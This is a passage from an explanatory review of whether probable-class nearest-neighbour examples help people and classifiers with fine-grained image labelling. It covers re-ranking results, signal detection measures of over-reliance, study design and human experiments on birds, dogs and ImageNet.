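# Do nearest-neighbour and probable-class examples help people classify fine-grained images?

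## The question and how studies score the answer

An image classifier is a program that assigns a photograph to one class from a fixed list. Fine-grained classification uses classes that look much alike, such as species of tern, breeds of dog or models of car. Most people know few of these classes well, so a class name alone gives them little help in deciding whether to accept the program's answer. Researchers have therefore tried adding labelled photographs that resemble the input, so that people can compare for themselves.

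*PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a case where showing examples only from the predicted class can mislead people. A classifier labels a photograph of an Elegant Tern as a Caspian Tern, and the screen shows five photographs of Caspian Terns that all look very like the bird in the input. Someone who has never had to compare terns will probably accept the label. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues' slides for a conference talk on the same work, *Probable-class Nearest-neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy*, give the classifier's scores as 64% for Caspian Tern and 31% for Elegant Tern. The right species was in second place, but nothing on the screen showed this. If the screen instead shows one Caspian, one Elegant, one Least, one Forster's and one Arctic Tern, the person can at least see that other species are plausible.

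Experiments can test whether people do better with the second set of pictures, and the result depends a good deal on which test people take.

### How the pictures get onto the screen

The last layer of a classifier's neural network produces one score for each class. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and interfaces usually show the highest as a percentage of "confidence". A confidence of 64% does not necessarily mean that such answers are right 64% of the time. The class with the highest score is the predicted class, or top-1. The K classes with the highest scores, including the predicted class, are the probable classes, or top-K. With K = 5, the probable classes for the tern are the five species just listed.

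Finding the look-alikes takes one more piece of the network. In a ResNet-50, a standard image network that several of these studies use, the layers before the last one reduce a photograph to a 7 × 7 grid with 2,048 numbers at each position. Averaging over the grid leaves a single list of 2,048 numbers, which can be written $f(x)$ for a photograph $x$. The same calculation gives a list for every training photograph, and the distance between two photographs is then

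$$D(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{2048}\bigl(f_i(x)-f_i(y)\bigr)^2}.$$

An input's nearest neighbour is the training photograph with the smallest distance to it. *PCNN* (Nguyen and colleagues) uses the L2 distance. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) also uses the L2 distance, but on features from a smaller network, ResNet-34. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) uses the cosine distance, which compares the directions of the two images' feature lists but not their lengths.

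The searches differ more in which photographs they cover. For predicted-class examples, the search covers only training photographs of the predicted class and keeps the nearest few, three in the 2021 paper and up to five in the 2022 paper. For probable-class examples, it runs once inside each of the K probable classes and keeps the single nearest photograph from each. This display is called *PCNN*, short for probable-class nearest neighbours. Both displays can fit in the same five slots, but the predicted-class display fills all five with one species. If the predicted class is Caspian Tern, it shows the five Caspian Terns most like the input, whether or not the input is a Caspian Tern.

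The second display helps only if it includes the right class, which it usually does. *PCNN* reports that a ResNet-50 tested on the standard bird photographs ranks the right species first in 85.86% of images and among the top five in 97.48%. These figures imply that when the predicted class is wrong, the right one is among the other four about 82% of the time.

In some set-ups the retrieved pictures also help to determine the label. One of the classifiers in the 2022 paper predicts by a vote among the 20 nearest training photographs, and the person sees up to five of those that voted for the winning class. The labels that people judged in *PCNN* also depend on a search. A classifier first scores the classes. A second network, the comparator, then compares the input with the nearest neighbour from each probable class and scores how likely the two photographs are to show the same class. Multiplying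 the two scores gives the final ranking, and the person sees the top-ranked class as the label. In the 2021 paper, the network predicts the label before the search, so the examples are evidence about the input but reveal rather little about how the network reached its prediction.

Three public collections of photographs recur in this research:

| Collection | Classes | Training images | Test images |
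|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 (Caltech-UCSD Birds) | 200 bird species | 5,994 | 5,794 |
| Stanford Dogs | 120 breeds | 12,000 | 8,580 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 models | 8,144 | 8,041 |

That leaves about 30 training photographs for each bird species and 100 for each dog breed, so a search within one class has fairly few images to choose from. Each car class specifies the body type and year as well as the model ("Suzuki Aerio Sedan 2007"). Dogs are hard to classify because different breeds resemble one another while dogs of a single breed vary a lot. Lay people also know much less about breeds than about everyday objects, as Nguyen and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper. Stanford Dogs is a subset of ImageNet, a general collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. Many networks are trained on ImageNet first, so some may have already been trained on dog photographs used in the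 later tests.

### What "accuracy" can mean

A study that reports higher human accuracy may have measured any of several things, and they come apart easily.

In the most common task, accept-or-reject, the person sees the input and the AI's label, with or without examples, and says whether the label is right. Random guessing scores 50% on average. A "no" counts as correct whenever the label is wrong, so someone who rejects "Caspian Tern" because the bird looks like a Forster's Tern is scored as correct even if it is an Elegant Tern. On CUB-200, a rejection leaves 199 possible species. A "no" is useful if the person's job is to catch errors and pass them to an expert, but not very useful if they want to know what the bird is.

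In a choice task, the person picks the class from several candidates, which is closer to what a birdwatcher with a phone wants. Random guessing scores lower, at 20% with five candidates. Accuracy can also be limited, because nobody can pick a species that the list leaves out. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) used a similar task in which participants saw four predictions for one photograph, each with its own explanation, and had to find the correct one. The researchers hid the class names so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge.

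The last possible measure is learning. People study examples, then name the class of new photographs without seeing a label or any examples. People who classify well with the AI's help may not do well on this test, because they can match pictures on a screen without remembering the features that distinguish the classes. These tests also need to separate learning about the classes from learning about the model. According to Kim and colleagues, Fel and colleagues first showed people a model's predictions with explanations, then asked them to predict the model's output for a new image without an explanation. A high score on that test reflects knowledge of the model, including its mistakes, and someone could earn one without knowing anything about birds.

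Some designs fit none of these. *ProDG* (2026), for instance, showed people one explanation built from the classes the network scored highest and another built from random classes.

The "distinction task" in *HIVE* has four predictions, while in *PCNN* the same name refers to accepting or rejecting a single label, even though *PCNN* cites *HIVE* for the term. The closest task in *HIVE* to accept-or-reject is the "agreement task", in which people rate their confidence in one prediction. A score of 40% is well above guessing on the *HIVE* distinction task but below guessing on the *PCNN* one, so comparing results by task name is meaningless.

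### Accepting too much, rejecting too much

On an accept-or-reject task, a person can accept the AI's answer when it is wrong, which is called over-reliance, or reject it when it is right, which is called false rejection. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses "underreliance" for much the same thing as false rejection. A single accuracy figure combines the two errors. A display that makes people more suspicious of the AI will usually reduce over-reliance and increase false rejection.

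Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates how well people discriminate from how ready they are to say yes. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that it applies wherever someone must tell two types of stimulus apart. Here the two types are right and wrong AI answers. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) sets out the model behind the measures: an observer has some amount of evidence on each trial and says yes when that amount exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity, or d′, is the distance between the evidence distributions for the two types of trial, in units of their spread. It doesn't depend on where the threshold sits. In the accept-or-reject task,

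$$d' = z(\text{rate of accepting right answers}) - z(\text{rate of accepting wrong answers}),$$

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often has a d′ of zero, however trusting or suspicious that person is.

In an invented example, two groups each judge 100 right labels and 100 wrong ones, and each group sees a different kind of display.

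| | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Correct decisions | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 93 | 69 | 93 + 31 = 124 | 62% | 0.98 |
| Second group | 69 | 31 | 69 + 69 = 138 | 69% | 0.99 |

With the second display, accuracy is seven points higher and over-reliance falls from 69% to 31%, but d′ barely changes. The second group rejects labels more often but is no better at telling right ones from wrong ones, and its false rejections are higher, at 31% compared with 7%.

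Saying no more often raises accuracy here because the first group's threshold was far too lenient for a test in which half the labels are wrong. According to notes on signal detection from the University of Birmingham, the proportion correct with equal numbers of right and wrong labels is 0.5 + (H − F)/2, where H and F are the two acceptance rates in the formula for d′. For a fixed d′, this proportion is highest when the threshold is midway between the two distributions, and the second group's threshold happens to be exactly there. If most labels were right, as they are for a good classifier in ordinary use, the same change could easily lower accuracy.

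The extra rejections can still be useful. When a wrong acceptance has serious consequences and a false rejection only leads to a second look, the second group is preferable. But accuracy can rise without a higher d′, which is needed to claim that people became better at spotting errors.

The simple formula for d′ assumes that the evidence has the same spread for right and wrong labels, which may be false. The formula also fails when an acceptance rate is 0 or 1. For example, z(1) is infinite, so a person who accepts every right label has no finite d′ without some correction. This will happen fairly often in a session of 30 trials with perhaps 15 right labels, so it helps to have both acceptance rates as well as d′.

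### Which groups a study has to compare

The most ambitious result would be complementary accuracy, in which the person and AI together are more accurate than either alone. Measuring it requires two baselines, the accuracy of the person alone and of the AI alone, and both are harder to establish than they seem.

Experimenters tend to use as many wrong labels as right ones, because a good classifier otherwise makes too few errors to study. *PCNN* and the 2022 paper each drew on 300 right and 300 wrong labels for a classifier. Accepting every AI label on such a sample gives an AI-alone score of 50% by construction, so beating that score is not impressive. A fair comparison has to use the mix of right and wrong labels that the classifier produces in practice, or reweight the results to match it. It should probably also let the AI reject some of its own labels, as Nguyen and colleagues did in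 the 2021 paper by accepting a dog label only when its score was at least 0.50.

The human baseline requires a group that works without AI. Without one, a study can't detect whether the AI's label misleads people into doing worse than they would have done unaided. If it does, examples that repair part of the damage would look helpful compared with the label alone, even though people would have done better with neither. Berger and colleagues had such a baseline in all ten of the datasets they analysed, which ranged from skin-cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection. A no-AI group is harder to arrange for an accept-or-reject task, because the question itself ("is this a Caspian Tern?") contains the AI's label. Asking that group to name the bird removes the label but also changes the task, so the two scores aren't on the same scale.

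To isolate the effect of the examples, a study also needs a label-only group, which sees the same photographs and AI labels but no examples. If people with a label and examples beat a no-AI group, the label alone may explain the difference. A lay person who copies a classifier that is right on 86% of bird photographs will beat almost any unaided lay person, even if the examples are useless. Both groups need the same photographs and labels because differences in either could affect accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this problem in the 2022 paper, which compared people who worked with different classifiers and so got different images and AI decisions.

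Control groups in published studies often see more than their names suggest. Before every bird trial in the 2022 paper, all participants, including those in the group without explanations, saw six representative photographs of the predicted species. The 2021 paper did something similar with three photographs. These comparisons therefore test what nearest neighbours add for people who have just seen other pictures of the same class. The effect could well be larger, or go the other way, for people who have seen none. The 2022 paper also reports a "human-only" accuracy, which measures people's decisions after they have seen the AI's label and confidence score, so it is not a no-AI baseline.

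*PCNN* has neither control. Both of its groups saw the AI's label and five examples. One group's examples all came from one species, and the other's came from five. This comparison is a reasonable way to find out which set of pictures works better on that task, but it can't show whether either set is better than no pictures, or whether people would have done better without the AI.

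## Tests on classifiers alone: comparing the input with each probable class

The *PCNN* experiment with people lacked controls that are easy to add when testing a program, because the same classifier can label the same test photographs with and without the retrieved pictures. Any difference in accuracy then comes from the pictures or from the network that compares them. In *PCNN*, Nguyen and colleagues ran this test on ten classifiers, and accuracy rose for all ten, by between half a percentage point and nearly twelve points.

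### Re-ranking the ten most probable classes

The method leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a step after it. Call the classifier C and the comparator S. For an input photograph $x$:

1. C scores every class, and the method keeps the ten with the highest scores.
2. A search finds the nearest neighbour of $x$ in each of these classes.
3. S compares $x$ with one of these neighbours at a time and gives each pair a score between 0 and 1.
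4. The method multiplies C's score for each class by S's score for that class's neighbour.
5. The class with the largest product becomes the new label.

If $n_k$ is the neighbour from class $k$, the final score is $C_k(x)\times S(x,n_k)$. The conference slides by Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, *Probable-class Nearest-neighbor Explanations Improve AI & Human Accuracy*, give the numbers for the Elegant Tern that C labelled as a Caspian Tern:

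| Class | C | S | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspian Tern | 64% | 0.33 | 21% |
| Elegant Tern | 31% | 0.99 | 31% |
| Least Tern | 2% | 0.02 | about 0% |
| Forster's Tern | 1% | 0.00 | about 0% |
| Arctic Tern | 1% | 0.00 | about 0% |

The products don't add up to 100%, but only their order matters. Elegant Tern ranks first because its S score is three times Caspian Tern's, while Caspian Tern's C score is only about twice Elegant Tern's. If C had given Caspian Tern 80% and Elegant Tern 15%, the same S scores would have kept Caspian Tern, the wrong label, first by 26% to 15%.

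S can still overturn C's top prediction, even a very confident one, when S scores that class close to zero. In one car example from *PCNN*, C gives 89% to an Aston Martin and 5% to a Ferrari FF, which is the right answer. S gives them 0.00 and 0.99, so the Ferrari moves to first place.

The method can choose only from the ten classes, but this rarely matters. For the ResNet-50s, the right class was among the ten for 98.64% of bird photographs, 99.38% of cars and 99.49% of dogs.

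### Training the comparator on hard pairs

S starts from a copy of the layers in C that produce the 7 × 7 grid of features. Attention layers then update the numbers at each grid position using those at other positions, first within each photograph and then across the two. A small four-layer network turns the result into a single score.

Nguyen and colleagues built the training pairs from C's rankings. They paired each training photograph with its ten nearest neighbours from the same class ("same class" pairs) and with the single nearest photograph from each wrong class in C's top ten ("different class" pairs). C classifies nearly all of its training photographs correctly, so its top ten normally contains the right class and nine wrong ones. That makes 19 pairs per photograph, or 113,886 pairs from the 5,994 bird photographs.

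These pairs are hard because C ranks similar-looking species close together. Pairs from random species would mostly be easy. S could tell a tern from a hummingbird by its overall shape, so it could do well in training without learning much about bills. When Nguyen and colleagues trained S with random wrong classes, re-ranking reached 86.55% on birds, compared with 85.83% for C alone and 88.59% with hard pairs. Using random classes therefore removed roughly three quarters of the gain over C alone.

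On a balanced set of hard test pairs, S is right about 94% of the time for birds, 95% for cars and 92% for dogs. Using three classes per photograph instead of ten lowers the bird figure to 87.49%, and using fifteen raises it very slightly. Nguyen and colleagues chose ten partly by looking at accuracy on the test photographs, which ideally should not influence design decisions. The bird results may therefore be slightly too high, though probably not by enough to explain the whole gain.

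### The gains on birds, cars and dogs

The ten classifiers are ResNets with 18, 34 or 50 layers. Nine were pretrained on ImageNet, a general photograph collection. The other was pretrained on iNaturalist, which contains photographs of wild species, and this gave it a large initial advantage in classifying birds.

| Photographs | Classifier C | C alone | Re-ranked by S only | Re-ranked by C × S | Gain over C |
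|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | ResNet-50 (iNaturalist) | 85.83% | 87.72% | 88.59% | +2.76 |
| CUB-200 | ResNet-18 | 60.22% | 66.78% | 71.09% | +10.87 |
| CUB-200 | ResNet-34 | 62.81% | 71.92% | 74.59% | +11.78 |
| CUB-200 | ResNet-50 | 62.98% | 71.63% | 74.46% | +11.48 |
| Stanford Cars | ResNet-18 | 86.17% | 85.70% | 88.27% | +2.10 |
| Stanford Cars | ResNet-34 | 82.99% | 83.57% | 86.02% | +3.03 |
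| Stanford Cars | ResNet-50 | 89.73% | 89.90% | 91.06% | +1.33 |
| Stanford Dogs | ResNet-18 | 78.75% | 75.34% | 79.58% | +0.83 |
| Stanford Dogs | ResNet-34 | 82.58% | 80.82% | 83.62% | +1.04 |
| Stanford Dogs | ResNet-50 | 85.82% | 83.39% | 86.31% | +0.49 |

For the best bird classifier, the gain is about 160 more correct labels out of 5,794. Training S three times from different random starting points moved the result by about 0.17 points either way, so a lucky training run doesn't explain the gain. But if S had put the right class first whenever it was among the ten, the gain would have been nearly 13 points, about five times as large.

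Differences in starting accuracy can't fully explain the differences in gain, although Nguyen and colleagues point out that weaker classifiers often gain more. The iNaturalist bird network and the ResNet-50 for dogs both start at about 85.8%, but the bird network gains 2.76 points and the dog network gains 0.49. S is worse at dogs than at birds, and all three dog classifiers lose accuracy when its scores alone decide the order. Multiplying S's scores by C's turns those losses into small gains, so S must still add some information that C's scores don't contain.

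### What the gain depends on, and what it costs

Nguyen and colleagues also replaced S with simpler ways of comparing two photographs. In this test the comparison alone decides the order of C's top ten, without the multiplication:

| How the method compares two bird photographs | Accuracy on CUB-200 |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of C's features | 60.20% |
| Earth mover's distance, which matches the two grids patch by patch | 54.83% |
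| Small trained network on C's unchanged features | 83.76% |
| Same small network, with the features retrained as well | 87.31% |
| Full S, with attention layers | 87.72% |

C scores 85.83% without re-ranking. The features that are good enough for finding look-alikes within each class are therefore poor for choosing the best match among look-alikes from different classes. Most of the improvement comes from training on pairs, and the attention layers add only 0.41 points.

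The 60.20% figure is odd, because the 20-neighbour vote from the 2022 paper scores 85.46% using cosine similarity on the same kind of features. One neighbour is less reliable than twenty, but that probably doesn't explain a 25-point difference. It seems safer to conclude that plain similarity does worse than a trained comparison, without relying on the exact size of that gap.

The choice of photograph to represent a class affects S much less. Averaging its scores over three neighbours per class instead of one raises bird accuracy from 88.59% to 88.83%. Randomly discarding two thirds of the training photographs before the search lowers accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point on birds and not at all on dogs.

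Because of the extra comparisons, re-ranking took 64.55 seconds to label 1,000 photographs, about 7.3 times as long as the 8.81 seconds the ResNet-50 took alone. Skipping every class to which C gave a probability below 1% reduced the comparisons from ten per photograph to about 2.5 and the time to 28.95 seconds. Accuracy on birds fell only to 88.51%, so this version is probably the better choice in practice.

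A more basic problem is that the re-ranked system contains two trained networks instead of one, and combining two networks often raises accuracy even if neither retrieves anything. *PCNN* doesn't compare C × S with an ordinary pair of classifiers whose scores are averaged or multiplied. The results therefore show that the combined system works, but not how much of the gain comes from the retrieved photographs.

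### Does one comparator help any classifier?

Training a new S for every classifier would be inconvenient, so Nguyen and colleagues took the S built from the iNaturalist bird network and paired it with five other bird classifiers. These included ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes a photograph as a grid of patches, and NTS-Net, a network designed for fine-grained images. They concluded that a well-trained comparator works well with an arbitrary classifier.

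| Classifier C | C alone | Re-ranked by S only | Re-ranked by C × S |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 60.22% | 84.38% | 83.60% |
| ResNet-34 (ImageNet) | 62.81% | 84.74% | 83.83% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 62.98% | 84.52% | 83.62% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.40% | 87.66% | 88.45% |
| NTS-Net | 87.04% | 87.94% | 87.14% |

The three ResNets gain more than 20 points each from re-ranking, but all finish below the 85.83% that the iNaturalist network scores alone. S contains a retrained copy of that network, so anyone who has this S could get better results by using the iNaturalist network by itself. The ImageNet ResNet-50 reaches 74.46% with a comparator built from its own features, so about nine of its 20 or so points come from the iNaturalist network's better features. For these networks, S alone also does slightly better than the product, so including C's scores lowers accuracy.

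ViT-B/16 is much better evidence for the claim. Re-ranking raises its score from 82.40% to 88.45%, which is also higher than the iNaturalist network's 85.83% and the 87.66% from S alone, so both the classifier and S contribute. NTS-Net starts out stronger than the network behind S and gains 0.10 points from the product, or about six photographs, which is less than the usual variation between training runs. On this evidence, a comparator helps a classifier that is weaker than the network the comparator came from, and may do very little for a stronger one. All five tests used birds and the same S.

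### Classifiers have moved on

Newer classifiers are more accurate than these ResNets. Venkataramanan, Ickler and Denzler (2026), in *Learning Fine-Grained Visual Classification with Text as Privileged Information via Multimodal Distillation*, report that an ordinary ViT-B/16 scores 90.3% on CUB-200 and 91.6% on Stanford Dogs, both above the best re-ranked results in *PCNN*. Their own classifier scores 92.8% and 95.1%. During training, a "teacher" network receives each photograph with a written description of its visible features, and a "student" network that receives only the photograph learns to reproduce the teacher's outputs and internal features. After training, the student classifies photographs without text.

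Some of the difference from *PCNN* comes from image size rather than the method. The networks in the 2026 paper take images of 448 × 448 pixels, compared with 224 × 224 in *PCNN*, so details such as a bill or a wing bar are shown with four times as many pixels. The dog figures also need some caution, because the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains the Stanford Dogs images.

Classifiers that build an explanation into their decision have also improved. Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) report in *OPAL* that a classifier tying each label to a few specific regions of the photograph is more accurate than the plain versions of the same networks. Re-ranking could still help when applied to a newer classifier's output. But a network with 92.8% accuracy leaves about half as many errors on bird images to correct as one with 85.83%, and the NTS-Net result gives little reason to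 expect an old comparator to correct them.

### Vision-language models that retrieve and compare

General vision-language models, which take images and text together and answer in text, can be weak at identifying species. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) tested several on bird photographs, and all of them became less accurate as the classes became finer. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-flash were among those that struggled with closely related species. The same paper fine-tuned LLaVA, an older open model, on each collection. LLaVA then reached about 86% accuracy on CUB-200, 88% on Stanford Dogs and 92% on Stanford Cars, roughly the same as the re-ranked ResNets.

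One remedy is to retrieve a short list first, much as *PCNN* does. *SARE* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses only three labelled photographs per class and does no training. CLIP, a network that gives matching images and texts similar features, selects ten candidate classes by comparing the input with an average of each class's photographs and with a written description of the class. If the best match looks reliable, the system stops there. Otherwise, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B receives the input photograph, the ten class names and up to eight written rules, and chooses a name.

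The rules come from earlier mistakes. The system tries to classify its own labelled photographs, and after each error the model writes down what would have separated the two classes, such as checking whether a dog's tail is straight or curls over its back. These rules account for a good part of the result:

| Version of SARE | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval only | 73.02% | 58.24% |
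| Retrieval, then choice by the model | 81.36% | 76.01% |
| Retrieval, then choice by the model with written rules | 90.76% | 84.29% |

The model uses a short list of probable classes, as in *PCNN*, but never receives photographs of the candidates. Its gain over retrieval is therefore not evidence for or against displaying neighbours. If anything, it suggests that describing what to look for helps a lot, since the rules add more than eight points on both collections.

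Yang and colleagues also report 99.34% on Stanford Cars, which is hard to take at face value. Their system sends about 60% of the car photographs to the vision-language model because retrieval gives low-confidence results for them. To reach that score, the model would have to classify about 99.3% of these harder cases correctly. The same calculation for the dog photographs gives about 83% on the harder cases. Nguyen and colleagues also found identical photographs with two different labels in Stanford Cars, which makes a nearly perfect score even harder to reach. The model's original training data may have included these public photographs, which could explain the score, but Yang and colleagues don't test this.

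*UniFGVC* (2025) uses a model to turn each photograph into a structured text description of its visible attributes, then retrieves the labelled examples that match best. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, it scores 78.80% on birds, 65.23% on dogs and 94.60% on cars.

*Indexing Multimodal Language Models for Large-scale Image Retrieval* (2026) describes a method much closer to S. The model receives the input and one retrieved photograph and answers yes or no to whether they show the same object. The system then uses these answers to re-rank the search results. The model needs no special training. But the test measured how well the system finds other pictures of the same object, which may be a very different problem from telling two tern species apart.

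In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) gave models one or five labelled photographs from each of two to four classes, then a new photograph to classify. The four image collections covered everyday objects, textures, flowers and pets. Using five examples per class instead of one raised accuracy by 7.0 points, while adding more classes lowered it.

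The main question was how having to explain its answer affects a model's accuracy. Average accuracy was 93.8% when models gave only a label and 90.1% when they also had to write their reasons as formal logical statements. Most of that drop comes from one small model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1% to 83.0%. The other three fell by less than one point on average. With explanations in ordinary prose, average accuracy was about 93.6%, almost the same as with a label only. This fits with *You May Speak Freely* (Lawrence, Saha and colleagues, 2025), which let models answer in free text, extracted the class name afterwards, and found better results on seven fine-grained collections.

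Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues also had another model grade the explanations. Naming features that separate the chosen class from the alternatives correlated with correct answers more consistently than any other graded quality (a rank correlation of about 0.3 in most conditions). An easy photograph could produce both, so this doesn't show that naming such features causes better answers. The trials didn't single out classes that people or models tend to confuse, so they were probably much easier than choosing among five terns.

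### From a classifier to a person

The gain from C × S shows that the input and its neighbours contain information that can correct some of C's mistakes, so a person looking at the same pictures could in principle correct them too. But S learned which differences matter from more than 100,000 labelled pairs of birds, and a lay person usually has no such training. Someone who picks the most similar-looking bird may be closer to the untrained comparisons, which made C worse.

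People also have no formula for weighing a good match with the Elegant Tern against a confident prediction of "Caspian Tern", whereas S's score changes the ranking by an exact amount. However, S compares the input with one neighbour at a time and never compares the neighbours with each other. A person who sees all five together might notice that two species differ in the bill, and then check the bill in the input.

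The machine's gain doesn't carry over to people's scores either, because the *PCNN* experiment asked people to judge labels that C × S had already produced. The wrong labels were ones that re-ranking had failed to correct or had introduced. According to Nguyen and colleagues, photographs that S wrongly matches often look very alike. Even when S wrongly accepts one of the ResNet-50's bird labels, its average score is about 0.92. To do better than S on such labels, people would have to use information in the pictures that S doesn't, or reject labels more often.

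## Experiments that show examples of the predicted class only

Two experiments asked lay people to accept or reject an AI's label, using examples of the predicted class. Unlike the *PCNN* experiment, both included a control group that saw the AI's label and confidence score but no examples. On dogs and birds, plain examples did not raise accuracy when half or more of the labels were wrong. The examples appear considerably more helpful when the results are adjusted to the mix of right and wrong labels that a good classifier produces.

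### Three neighbours for dogs and everyday objects

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation scores* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) reports a study of 320 lay people recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. 161 people judged labels for ImageNet photographs, which show everyday objects as well as animals, and 159 judged labels for photographs of dogs. Both groups saw labels from the same AI, a ResNet-34.

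Everyone saw the input and the AI's label and confidence score. One group saw nothing else, and another also saw the input's three nearest neighbours from the predicted class. The other three groups each saw a different kind of heatmap, which highlights part of the input. GradCAM computes its heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. Extremal perturbation searches for the small part of the input that gives the predicted class the highest score. Salient object detection highlights the most prominent object and ignores the classifier, so it tests whether a heatmap can help even when it is unrelated to the AI's decision.

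Participants practised on five questions with feedback, then answered 40 more. Ten of the 40 were attention checks with obvious answers. The researchers kept only people who got all ten right on ImageNet, or at least eight on dogs, and scored them on the other 30 questions.

For each collection, the experiment used 150 photographs that the ResNet labelled correctly, 150 that it labelled wrongly and 150 adversarial photographs. An adversarial photograph has been altered to make the network label it wrongly, but the changes are so small that a person will hardly notice them. Two thirds of the labels were therefore wrong, and someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%.

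| Display | ImageNet accuracy | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Dogs accuracy | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.44% | 85.6% | 39.2% | 61.71% | 75.1% | 58.3% |
| GradCAM | 72.58% | 89.1% | 40.6% | 60.56% | 77.9% | 60.5% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 86.7% | 39.7% | 56.67% | 79.0% | 67.5% |
| Salient object | 72.06% | 83.8% | 39.6% | 61.67% | 71.2% | 53.8% |
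| Three neighbours | 76.08% | 89.3% | 36.7% | 57.20% | 79.6% | 67.0% |

The accuracy columns cover all the photographs, and the acceptance columns leave out the adversarial ones.

On ImageNet, people shown examples accepted more right labels and fewer wrong ones than people shown only a confidence score. Sensitivity, calculated from the group acceptance rates, was about 1.58 with examples and 1.34 with only a confidence score. This difference is about two standard errors, so it is probably real, but the evidence is not strong. Nguyen and colleagues report that the examples group did significantly better than the GradCAM and salient-object groups, but report no such result for the confidence-only group.

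On dogs, the examples group did significantly worse than the confidence-only group. Over-reliance rose from 58% to 67%, and people also accepted more of the right labels. Sensitivity was very low in both groups, about 0.47 without examples and 0.39 with them. So the examples mainly made people more likely to accept a label. Most labels in the test were wrong, and both groups would have done better by rejecting all of them.

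The salient-object heatmap had the opposite effect for dog images. Its users accepted the fewest wrong labels of any group, but also the fewest right ones, and their sensitivity was about 0.46, almost the same as with no heatmap. Nguyen and colleagues think people rejected labels because the heatmaps were poor and covered either the whole dog or something irrelevant, which suggests that a visibly bad explanation can reduce over-reliance.

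### Why dogs came out differently

The paper attributes this to prior knowledge, since about half of ImageNet's classes are man-made things, many of them familiar. Before each question, participants said whether they knew the class. Those who were shown examples said yes on 82% of ImageNet questions but only 39% of dog questions.

Within the dog experiment, however, knowing the breed made almost no difference. People shown examples scored 56% on breeds they said they knew and 58% on the others. Knowing a breed may not be enough to tell it from a similar one, such as a malamute from an Eskimo dog.

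How closely the examples resemble the input when the label is wrong probably matters more. In one ImageNet case, the network labels a bee eater as a lorikeet, and anyone can see that the three lorikeets shown have a blue and orange pattern that the input lacks. When the network labels an Eskimo dog as a malamute, the three dogs shown look much like the input, and a lay person will tend to take them as confirmation of the label.

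Results within ImageNet fit this account. Nguyen and colleagues call a photograph easy when the network is right with confidence of at least 0.8 or wrong with confidence below 0.3. Examples raised people's accuracy on easy photographs from 85% to 93%, but lowered it from 74% to 71% on medium photographs, where confidence was between 0.4 and 0.6. Some of that drop may come from the official labels, which were debatable for about 63% of the medium photographs that the examples group got wrong.

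The effect of examples differed more between the two collections when the photographs were adversarial. On ImageNet, people with examples rejected 75% of the adversarial labels, about four points more than people without. On dogs, the overall scores imply that examples cut the rejection rate from about 68% to 58%. The attack often changes the label to a closely related breed, such as from collie to Shetland sheepdog, so the neighbours again seem to match the photograph.

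### The same results with a realistic mix of labels

People's accuracy on a test with 67% wrong labels is a poor guide to their accuracy in ordinary use, where the classifier is right about 77% of the time on dogs. To estimate the latter, Nguyen and colleagues sorted the unaltered photographs into six bins by difficulty (easy, medium or hard) and by whether the label was right or wrong. A photograph was hard if the network was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. They then weighted people's accuracy in each bin by how common such photographs are.

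On dogs, this estimate gives an accuracy of 82.88% for people with examples and about 76.5% for people with only a confidence score. Examples raise accuracy by more than six points in the estimate, though they lowered it by 4.5 points in the experiment. The reversal comes from one bin, where examples made people less likely to reject AI labels that were confident and correct. Such labels make up 71% of the weighted photographs, and people accepted 97% of them with examples but only 87% without. This difference adds about 7.7 points, so examples slightly lowered accuracy across the other five bins combined.

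The 82.88% also exceeds the 81.14% that the AI scores alone when it accepts labels with confidence of at least 0.50 and rejects the rest. This doesn't establish complementary accuracy, because the two figures cover different photographs. The AI's score includes the dogs with confidence scores from 0.3 to 0.4 and from 0.6 to 0.8, about 22% of the total, which the bins leave out.

Easy photographs make up 74% of those in the bins, and the AI's rule is right about all of them by definition. It is wrong about all the hard ones and, judging by how its accuracy changes as the cut-off moves, right about slightly more than half of the medium ones. Its overall accuracy on these photographs is therefore about 85%, two percentage points higher than that of people with examples.

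The same correction on ImageNet also puts the AI's accuracy at about 85%, the same as that of people who saw only a confidence score. People who saw examples reached about 89%, so they still did better than both on everyday objects.

A smaller ImageNet experiment tested 11 machine-learning researchers. The six with examples scored 76.67% and the five with GradCAM scored 68.00%. The experiment had no confidence-only group, and 11 people are too few to support firm conclusions. Knowing how the method works doesn't seem to have helped, since lay people with the same examples scored 76.08%.

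### Marking the patches that match

For the 2022 paper, Nguyen and colleagues built classifiers that choose a label by comparing the input with training photographs. They also marked the parts of the pictures that the classifiers had matched.

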